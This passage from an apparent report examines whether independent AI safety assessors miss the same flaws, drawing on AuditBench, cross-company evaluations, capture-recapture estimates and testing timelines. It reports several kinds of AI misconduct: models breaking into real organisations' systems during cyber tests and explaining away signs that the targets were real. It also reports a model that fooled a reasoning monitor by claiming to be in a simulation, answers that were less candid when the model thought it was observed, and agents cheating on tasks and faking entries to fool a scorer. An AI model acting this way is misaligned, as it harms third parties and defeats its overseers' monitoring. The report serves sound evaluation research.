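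Four agents with independent misses would do about as well as the many agents did, at 43 per cent, if the pooling never lost a correct answer. The many agents may have done no better because some of them fixated on the same wrong ideas, or because the pooling discarded some right answers. We can't tell which from the two figures alone.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to audit. They planted 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and trained four versions of a model with each behaviour. An AI investigator then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each examination it could make ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

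By default the investigator could only chat with the model. In one variation it could also read the results of Petri, an open-source Anthropic tool that runs test conversations with a model and picks out the most worrying ones. The two set-ups had similar overall success rates (35.5 per cent for chat alone and 30.9 per cent with Petri) but were good at finding different things.

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's results as well |
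|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

If every run on a behaviour had the same chance of success, two runs with chat alone would both miss 27 per cent of the time, averaged over the two behaviours. Two runs with Petri would both miss 15.4 per cent of the time. One run of each kind would both miss 14.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 15.6 per cent expected if their misses were independent. The railway experiment found the same negative covariance among people, but this example overstates it, because Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these two behaviours for the difference between the set-ups, and the four versions of each model weren't equally hard to audit.

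The animal welfare result also supports letting a second team finish its own search before it sees anyone else's findings. The investigator with Petri's results could still do everything the other could, but it found that behaviour far less often. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in the default runs, and in half of those summary runs it used the questions to follow up ideas taken from Petri. People may be less easily led than this agent.

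Adding a different tool can help far more than repeating the same test. In one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 15 of 16 when it also had a tool that tried many different openings for the model's answers. At the chat-only rate, it would need 43 independent runs to have as good a chance of finding the behaviour as in one run with the extra tool.

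But variety hardly helped with the models that were hardest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then been trained not to confess it. With nine of the twelve extra tools, the investigator did worse than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. So tools that work in quite different ways can still be of little help with the same flaws. Unlike in the four-team game, tools that look inside the model were also less useful overall than the best ones that only prompt it. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often used its tools badly, so human experts might get more out of them.

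### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both reported on the same six models, two from Anthropic and four from OpenAI, so it might be possible to compare their findings flaw by flaw.

In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly tested for different things. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, looked at flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to evade oversight. OpenAI (2025) looked at which instructions a model follows when they conflict, jailbreaks, invented facts and scheming. The tests overlapped most clearly on harmful requests, where both companies found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more compliant than OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This shows that the companies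 agreed on which models were worse, but not how many individual flaws they both found.

The choice of method affected even this kind of comparison. Bowman and colleagues used two AI auditors, both versions of Claude. The first held long conversations based on 250 scenarios, and o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's models on most measures. The second carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, usually with many short attempts, and o3 showed no advantage over the Claude 4 models. A developer that had engaged only one of these auditors would have had no reason to doubt the ranking it produced.

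Scoring also affected the results. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. Its own reasoning models scored better than Anthropic's, but when its researchers read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader. The grader had often marked answers as harmful when the model had steered the user towards something legal. Part of the gap was real, because the Claude models were more easily fooled by requests rephrased as questions about the past. Without reading the answers, an outsider couldn't have told this flaw from the grader's errors.

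Unfamiliarity with a model can also cause errors. Anthropic's main auditing set-up was built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the set-up's tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. An assessor that brings its own set-up may find flaws the developer would miss, but it may also report flaws that the set-up caused.

OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, though some tests covered less conventional subjects, such as whistleblowing and spiritual talk. This suggests that OpenAI already knew about much of what Anthropic found. But OpenAI wrote this after seeing the results, and flaws can seem familiar in hindsight. The claim would have been more convincing if OpenAI had given a third party a dated list of known flaws before Anthropic began.

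No 2026 system card appears to describe two outside assessors' findings on the same risk in enough detail to compare them. Naming a second assessor wouldn't be enough, because both might have used the same tool. For example, the UK AI Security Institute used a pre-release version of Petri when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic.

### Joint exercises by government institutes

The international network of government AI institutes has published three joint testing exercises, with up to nine governments and other public bodies taking part. An exercise with nine participants may contain only one test, and so provide no parallel results to compare. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Other members mostly supplied translations, tasks or ratings. Kenya's institute, for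 instance, rated answers in one exercise and designed tasks in the next, but there is no record that it ran a model in either.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two models in ten languages, led by Singapore's institute. The institute ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin ones on slightly different computing set-ups. Repeating the same prompts can expose a technical fault, but not a flaw that none of the prompts would trigger.

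The exercise has one useful comparison, in which people and an AI judge rated the same answers as acceptable or not. They disagreed on more than 5 per cent of the answers in six of the ten languages, and most of all in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15 per cent). The disagreements arose most often when the model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

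The judge agreed with the human raters on 81 per cent of Japanese answers, but it could still be a very poor judge. Across both models and all languages, the raters found about 21 per cent of answers unacceptable, so a judge that approved every answer without reading it would have agreed with them about 79 per cent of the time. When flaws are uncommon, two assessors can agree on nearly every answer and still find few or none of the same flaws. A useful comparison has to count the flaws that both found and those that only one found, and leave out the answers that both thought were fine.

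People also disagreed for reasons unrelated to skill. The Canadian team judged Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A team in a country where the poem was still protected could reasonably have reported a flaw where the Canadians saw none. Assessors need to agree on what counts as a flaw before anyone can measure how often they find the same ones.

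For the third exercise, on AI agents that carry out tasks, the institutes used two AI judges as well as human raters. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the human raters could consult the judges' ratings. This probably saved time, but it makes agreement between the human raters and the AI judges weaker evidence that either was right. After the earlier exercise, Vij and colleagues had recommended blind testing.

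### A borrowed measurement from usability testing

The best-known comparison of many professional teams comes from usability testing, where testers look for features of a product that confuse or frustrate people. In *Comparative Usability Evaluation*, Molich, Ede and colleagues (2004) had nine organisations separately test the Hotmail website. The organisations reported 310 different problems, of which 232 (75 per cent) appeared in only one report and just two appeared in six or more. Even for tasks that most teams used, around 70 per cent of the findings appeared in only one team's report.

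Molich and Dumas found much the same in a later study, in which 17 professional teams examined a hotel's website. The teams reported 340 issues, 60 per cent of which were each found by only one team. Nine teams watched people use the site and the other eight relied on expert review, but there was no practical difference between the results of the two methods. So you can't always tell from teams' methods whether they will find the same flaws.

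Nobody planted the problems in these studies, so there was no independent list of real ones. A team that left out a problem may have missed it, or may have noticed it and thought it trivial. The studies therefore support engaging as many assessors as possible less strongly than they seem to. Jailbreaks, though, are usually easier to verify than complaints about a confusing menu.

The studies also don't show that the teams' misses were independent. Suppose a product has 300 flaws and two teams each find 30. If their findings were independent, they would share about 3. If they actually share 9, then 70 per cent of each team's findings are unique, but the overlap is still three times what would be expected by chance. So a developer can't conclude from two very different lists that its assessors miss flaws independently.

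### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap between assessors' findings can give an estimate of the total number of flaws. The method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If a quarter of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

For two assessors, A and B, the formula is:

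estimated total = (flaws A found × flaws B found) / flaws both found

The method works because the share of the flaws found by B that A also found estimates A's success rate. But the estimate is unbiased only if the flaws B finds are no easier or harder for A to find than the rest.

In the example with easy and hard flaws, there are 100 flaws and each assessor finds 60. Two similar assessors, who have trouble finding the same flaws, have 45 findings in common, while two with opposite strengths have only 27.

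| Pair | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Implied number left | Actual number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 45 | 75 | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| Independent | 36 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| Opposite strengths | 27 | 93 | 133 | 40 | 7 |

The estimate is right only for the independent pair. Of the other two pairs, it is lower for the one that missed more flaws. The developer with similar assessors would think 5 flaws remained when there were 25, and might release the model. The developer with the better pair would expect 40 more flaws when there were 7, and might pay for a long search that found very little.

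Similar assessors tend to share more flaws than independent ones would, so the formula's estimate is likely to be too low. A developer that has engaged two teams with much the same methods can therefore treat the result as a rough minimum. If the teams have found 75 flaws between them and the formula gives 80, at least 5 probably remain. When the assessors differ, the estimate could be too high or too low.

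The developer can check the estimate by engaging a third assessor. In the example, a third similar assessor would find about 8 new flaws, more than the estimated 5 remaining. If the first two had instead overlapped because a common cause hid 20 flaws from everyone, the third would find about 4, which would seem to confirm the estimate even though 21 flaws remained afterward. Capture-recapture can't count flaws that no assessor had any chance of finding.

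False alarms and poor matching also distort the estimate. Suppose each of the similar assessors also reports 10 flaws that don't exist, with none in common. The estimate rises from 80 to 109, which is closer to the truth, but only because the false reports inflated it. The estimate also rises when two assessors describe the same flaw differently, because the developer counts two findings instead of a match. If one team tests biology and the other tests cybersecurity, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula then divides by zero.

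The method is also unreliable when there are few findings. If two assessors each report 6 flaws and share 3, the estimated total is 12. If someone decides one of the matches was wrong, the estimate rises to 18. Most published AI assessments describe only a handful of serious flaws, so a developer would be unwise to base a release decision on this kind of estimate.

### Data that would measure correlation

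A proper measurement needs flaws that are known to be present, and researchers can plant them, as Ghanem and Al-Bander propose. The 56 models in *AuditBench* already contain such flaws and can be used to test automated auditors, but they are less suitable for testing people who have read about them. Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their narrow training may have changed a small, recognisable part of each model, whereas a flaw that emerged by accident could be more diffuse.

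One planted flaw is far too few to measure how often two assessors miss the same flaws. If both miss the same 25 per cent of flaws, like the similar pair in the example, a study would need about 90 unrelated flaws for the usual 95 per cent margin of error to exclude the independent pair's 16 per cent. *AuditBench* has only 14 distinct behaviours, and four versions of the same behaviour don't count as four unrelated flaws. A smaller study could still detect a much stronger correlation, and it would show which types of flaw everyone missed.

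At least three teams should work in parallel, without seeing one another's findings or the developer's. With only two, researchers couldn't tell whether the findings overlap because of a common cause or because some flaws are harder to find than others. If all the teams have the same access, a difference in results can't be explained by one team having seen more, as it could in the four-team game. Ideally, at least two teams would use similar methods and another a different one, so the study could compare overlap within a method with overlap between methods. Some models should have no planted flaw, to show how often teams agree on a false alarm.

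Each team should submit a dated list of flaws before anyone compares results, and a referee who doesn't know which team wrote which list should decide which entries match. The developer could then publish a table showing each flaw's type, its severity and which teams found it. An entry such as "flaw 17, jailbreak, serious, found by A and C" wouldn't tell an attacker how to exploit the flaw. Real engagements could produce the same table without planted flaws. It would omit any flaw that every team missed, but outsiders could see whether a third team had found anything new.

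## Shared vendors, shared tools and shared evidence

A table of which assessors found which flaws would show how much their findings overlap, but not why. One possible reason is that the assessors share tools, tests or documents.

When many developers use the same assessor, one fault in its equipment or methods can affect all of them. Suppose six developers each need a vendor to test their models' hacking skills, and any vendor has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault in a given year. If each developer has its own vendor and the faults are independent, the chance that all six developers are affected is one in a million. If they all share one vendor, it is 10 per cent. Each developer's own risk is 10 per cent either way, so none has a selfish reason to avoid a popular vendor, though the public might prefer that some did.

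### What happened at Irregular

In 2026 a fault of this kind was discovered at Irregular, the security company that tests models for several leading developers. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The developers first remove some of the model's safeguards so that the test measures what the model can do without them.

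Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of these exercises went wrong. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Irregular's machines did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude went online and broke into the systems of three real organisations.

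Anthropic discovered this only by reviewing its past test runs. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

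Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case in which an OpenAI model had attacked a real website because the site's name matched the fictional target's. In August Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had also exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Sharing a vendor exposed at least three developers to the same fault, but it probably also helped the warning spread.

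Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to human error. Its staff normally check that an invented company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but they missed the obscure website. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the log of a hacking test is full of suspicious activity.

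Irregular also says all the later disclosures refer to the same underlying issue, which began with a single test scenario. That may be true of the OpenAI and Meta cases. But Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the open connection must have affected more than one exercise.

### Three incidents that are easy to confuse

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) counts the Hugging Face attack among the incidents that involved Irregular. OpenAI says that its Irregular case was separate from that attack. The UK AI Security Institute had an incident of its own in the same month, which did not involve Irregular's equipment either.

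| | Hugging Face | Irregular | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test environment | OpenAI | Irregular | The institute |
| How the models got online | By exploiting an unknown software flaw | Through a connection that nobody meant to leave open | Through a connection that the institute opened on purpose |
| Whose models went out of bounds | OpenAI's | Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's | Anthropic's and OpenAI's |

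The institute wanted the models to be able to download tools, as a real attacker would. Its instructions named the networks they could attack but didn't explain how they could use the rest of the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 actions to try to compromise real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The activity in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for months, though it may have been harder to detect.

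All of these were containment failures. They show how many developers one vendor's mistake can reach, but not that Irregular overlooked a dangerous ability in any model or that two assessors missed the same flaw. A mistake that made dangerous models look safe could spread in the same way, and it might take longer to discover because there would be no hacked companies to draw attention to it.

The one missed finding was Anthropic's own. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by Claude. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. That auditing had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.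 Anthropic doesn't say whether outside assessors of the same models also missed the problem, so this isn't evidence of correlated failure.

### AI systems that read the evidence

Assessors of one model are more likely to miss the same flaws if they use the same AI system to analyse their evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand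 pages of analysis.

The investigators didn't catch some of these agents' errors for some time, and they expect that others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made that agent's conduct look better than it was. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating itself. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed scale, an auditor that shares the audited system's model family scores at most 1 out of 3 for its technology.

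Even so, Wijk and colleagues thought a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. A second team under the same pressure would probably have used AI too, and if it had also chosen GPT-5.6 Sol, it could easily have formed the same overly charitable picture.

Choosing another company's model would help less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 pairs of statements and asked whether one statement followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On average, the models were wrong about 32 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all nine would almost never be wrong on the same pair, but they were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per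 cent of the time.

Kohli calculates that the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. For a developer that checks every objection, the more important figure is the share of pairs that all nine got wrong. This was 5.1 per cent, about what two or three independent judges would achieve. Under this rule, nine judges are therefore much better than one but far worse than nine independent judges.

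Under majority voting, the panel was barely more accurate than its best member on one dataset (72.0 per cent against 71.8) and less accurate on a second (77.7 per cent against 84.2). More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

Classifying sentences is very different from auditing an AI system. Kohli also took a third of the pairs from those that people disagreed about most, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. But the result fits with a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which Kohli cites. In that study, models agreed on wrong answers 60 per cent of the time on some benchmarks.

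Ghanem and Al-Bander got their beta factor of 46 per cent for auditors that use a different company's model from Kohli's result. They compare it with the 0.5 to 5 per cent expected under IEC 61508, an engineering safety standard, for electronic equipment of deliberately different designs. They say the comparison is only indicative, but the gap is large.

### Why better AI judges may not help

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers. Three of the judges, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On this test, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models did.

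The three leading models' errors were much more strongly correlated with each other's (0.56) than with those of small models whose weights are public (0.07). A much weaker model can therefore be the better second judge. The comparison below applies these correlations to a leading model that is wrong 8 per cent of the time and a small one that is wrong 34 per cent of the time.

| Pair of judges | Both wrong, so the error stays hidden | Judges disagree, so a person must check |
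|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| One leading, one small | 3.6% | 35% |

With the mixed pair, a quarter fewer errors go unnoticed, but someone has to settle more than five times as many disagreements. A developer with no one to settle them may be better off using only the leading models. Hossain and colleagues found that a majority of the three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for a mixed panel of eleven. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0 per cent.

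Smaller changes achieve much less. Hossain and colleagues also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and adding the second copy to a panel was worth about a tenth of an independent vote. Rewording the question didn't reliably make the errors more different either. Two assessors who use the same model with different prompts therefore shouldn't count as having different tools.

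An AI-run search can also rule out less than it seems to. Anthropic's first review of its cyber tests relied on one and missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

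Anthropic also tested new monitors on the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the case involving Mythos 5 because the model claimed to be in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If several assessors had relied on that monitor, the same false claim could have misled all of them.

### Tests, documents and staff in common

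OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into in the way the task demands. A model that solved every solvable task without cheating would therefore score only 60 to 70 per cent, and two assessors who took that score at face value would both underestimate the model's ability. The impossible tasks also led agents to look for ways to cheat, and many joined the attack as a result.

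The Irregular scenario is another example of one faulty test affecting several evaluations. But nobody seems to have measured how often assessors miss the same flaw because they use the same tests.

There is better evidence on what happens when a developer selects the documents. OpenAI first gave the Hugging Face investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a larger, overlapping set of 1,196, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board where they coordinated the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits "substantially deepened" their understanding and led them to revise the report significantly. They had originally planned to stay for two days. If they had published after those two days, a second team with the same 285 transcripts might well have confirmed an account that the first team later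 changed.

The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. At least 96 of them, or about 7 per cent, contained entries that agents had faked while practising how to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. Any other assessor given those transcripts would have received the same fakes.

In routine work, assessors also depend on what the developer chooses to give them. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists receiving access to the model and its raw reasoning, written answers to its questions, and a set-up guide "for third-party assessors". If other assessors received the same guide, as its title suggests, an error in it could have affected them all. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, the company also chooses which of its staff Apollo Research can speak to and approves documents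 before Transluce sees them.

There is no public evidence that such selection has made two assessors miss the same flaw. That evidence would be hard to find, because the assessors can't discuss documents that neither has seen.

The evidence on staff is weaker still. The Hugging Face report carries the names of METR and Redwood Research, but in the version on METR's website, Wijk and colleagues describe the Redwood scientist as contracting with METR, so they were closer to one team than two separate organisations. METR also works inside OpenAI and Anthropic and will investigate Anthropic's four incidents. A weakness in its methods could therefore affect several developers, much as Irregular's mistake did.

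No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI assessors with similar backgrounds miss the same flaws. The closest evidence from another field is Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which programmers from two different universities still made the same mistakes.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make even assessors with different tools, documents and staff miss the same flaw. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

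The damage depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised a random 43 per cent and behaved well in all of them, an assessor could compensate by running about 75 per cent more tests. If it recognised the tests that would have exposed a flaw, running more like them would not help, even if another assessor ran them.

Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5's answers depended on who would see them. When researchers asked the model about its part in the Irregular incidents, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it no outside observer would see its answers. Several outside assessors asking the same question might therefore all get the less candid answer.

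In the Irregular incidents, Claude made the opposite error and repeatedly described real systems as simulated. This makes follow-up tests hard to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved in similar ways about 30 per cent of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about using the result to predict how they would behave on real systems.

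These findings suggest that test recognition could cause different assessors to miss the same flaw, but they don't measure how often this has happened.

### What would reduce each cause, and what it would cost

The surest way to prevent another incident like Irregular's is to disconnect the tests from the internet. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has done this until it has a new process for containing models. But Irregular says that some tests are less realistic without the internet, since real attackers use it. Someone other than the vendor could instead check the connections and invented names before each run, but that takes time, and Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. Spreading the work across several vendors would limit how much of the testing any one mistake could affect, but developers would have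 to pay for several test environments and find enough qualified firms to run them.

The developer can ask each assessor to use a different model family for its AI analysis tools and include at least one much weaker model, if it can afford to have people settle the disagreements. Ghanem and Al-Bander also recommend fixed checks, ordinary programs that apply a written rule and give the same result every time. They share no AI model with the system under audit, but they only find what their programmers thought to look for.

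People should also read some of the raw transcripts. If an AI tool misreads 5 per cent of transcripts, a person who reads 59 at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one that the tool misread. Reading 59 transcripts of a million tokens each would take about 3,000 hours, so in practice people will have to read excerpts, and they'll miss errors that are only noticeable in context.

Assessors that share tests could each write some of their own and keep them private, while still running a common set so that results are comparable. But good tests take scarce experts a long time to write, and outsiders can't easily check results from tests they aren't allowed to see.

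A developer can select documents with less bias by letting the assessor write the search rule. Someone should then check that the results are complete. The Hugging Face investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The check took far less work than reading everything, but it required a nearly complete copy of the board, and a developer may be reluctant to hand over that much confidential material.

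Assessors from other fields, such as financial audit or industrial safety, might look for different flaws. But they would need time to learn how AI systems work, and nobody has shown that the flaws they miss would differ enough from those current assessors miss to justify that time.

Assessors can get around test recognition by studying what models do in real use. Anthropic did something close to this by restarting Mythos 5 from points in its incident transcript and changing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the targets were real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An outside assessor would need the original transcripts and permission to rerun an unreleased model. If the records came from customers instead of a test, the developer would also have to protect those customers' privacy.

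## When assessors should work: before, during and after release

Even assessors with different tools and complete documents can all miss a flaw that didn't exist when they ran their tests. Developers keep training a model, adjusting its filters and connecting it to new tools until release, and often afterwards.

Suppose a share *d* of the released product's flaws arises after the version that the assessors tested, and that each assessor independently misses an older flaw with probability *m*. The chance that *n* early assessors all miss a flaw is then:

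P(all *n* miss) = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *m*^*n*

This is the beta-factor formula again, with timing as the common cause. If *d* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.4, two early assessors together miss 24.4 per cent of flaws, and twenty would still miss 10 per cent. If one of the two assessors tests the final version instead, they miss 18.4 per cent, because that assessor can also find the late flaws.

### What assessors can do at each moment

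During training, the developer can still change almost anything, including the training tasks, the rewards and the tests it plans to use. The Frontier Model Forum says reviews of test methods are most valuable early, while the developer can still refine the design.

Assessors who work during training may also learn why a model stops misbehaving. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice and report it. A later model that seems to misbehave much less may have improved, or may have learned to avoid detection. METR says traditional testing before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. However, capability scores measured during training soon go out of date as training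 continues.

A few weeks before release, assessors can measure the capabilities of a near-final model while the developer still has some time to respond. But they may not see the safeguards that will be in the released product. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests on several successive versions, with OpenAI's content filters switched off so that SecureBio could measure what the model knew about dangerous biology. After testing GPT-5.5 in the same way, SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion about how reliably the released product would refuse harmful requests.

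A model's risk rating can also change at this stage. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was published on 7 August, about four weeks before Astra's release. It announced that, after tests in the previous few days, OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had reached the most serious level on its scale for hacking ability. An assessor that had finished in July would have planned its work around a lower rating. A late change like this may come from further training or from better tests of an ability the model already had, and only further training adds to *d*.

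In the last days before release, assessors can examine the finished product with its filters and tools, and check that earlier fixes work. If they find a flaw, the developer can tighten a filter, remove a tool or postpone the release, but has no time to retrain the model. The findings become outdated as soon as the developer changes the model, a filter or a tool.

After release, assessors can study real use, and many more people attack the product. The Forum acknowledges that the most dangerous attacks might emerge only then. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards after OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations. The product refused 66 per cent of high-risk requests, compared with over 90 per cent for the best products on the same test. Because few people had access, OpenAI could still strengthen the filters before a wider release. A developer that publishes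 its model's weights can't do this, because it can't recall downloaded copies.

For some risks, public release is also too late a deadline. METR argued in a January 2025 post that models can be dangerous before public release, for example when a company's own staff use them. OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. To address risks inside the company, outside assessors would also need to finish before internal use begins.

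### Finding flaws in time to fix them

The two assessors would together miss the fewest flaws, only 16 per cent, if both tested the final version, but flaws found just before release may not be fixed in time. In the table, *d* is still 0.1 and *m* is still 0.4, and the developer is assumed to fix every flaw found early but only half of those found in the last days.

| Plan | Flaws nobody finds | Flaws left at release |
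|---|---|---|
| Two early assessors | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| One early, one on the final version | 18.4% | 32.2% |
| Two on the final version | 16% | 58% |
| Two early, one of whom returns to check what has changed | 18.4% | 21.4% |

Replacing an early assessor with a late one reduces the number of unknown flaws but leaves more flaws in the product overall, unless the developer can fix more than about 78 per cent of what the late assessor finds. A known flaw is less worrying than an unknown one, though, because the developer can warn customers or delay the release.

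The return visit works best for flaws left at release, and should take less time than a second full assessment. It depends on an honest and complete list of changes. It also works only if a change in one part of the product creates no flaws elsewhere, which is an optimistic assumption if the developer has retrained the model.

### How long assessors have had

Complaints about short access were already common in 2025. METR said it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in "only three weeks", and Anthropic said testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was arranged on "fairly short notice". In July 2025, the European Union's Code of Practice called at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations.

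In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect the testing periods stated in system cards and assessors' reports, and checked some by hand. The table gives the more recent periods, with SecureBio's own figure for Astra.

| Model | Release | Assessor | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
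| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
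| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

All of these periods are shorter than 20 business days. The 2026 periods are shorter than most from 2025, but they involve different assessors and many engagements have no published length, so the difference doesn't establish a trend. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. He expects the problem to get worse.

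Every engagement needs some set-up, which takes up a larger share of a short window than of a long one. If a team needs three days to connect its tools and fix errors, a 5-day window leaves two days for testing, while a 20-day window leaves 17. Making the window four times as long therefore gives the team eight and a half times as much testing time.

Short assessment periods can also make assessors' work more alike. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that teams with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. They do have time to use public benchmarks and shared collections of prompts. A developer that chooses three teams with different skills but gives each only five days might therefore get much the same standard tests from all of them.

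### Whether more time changes the result

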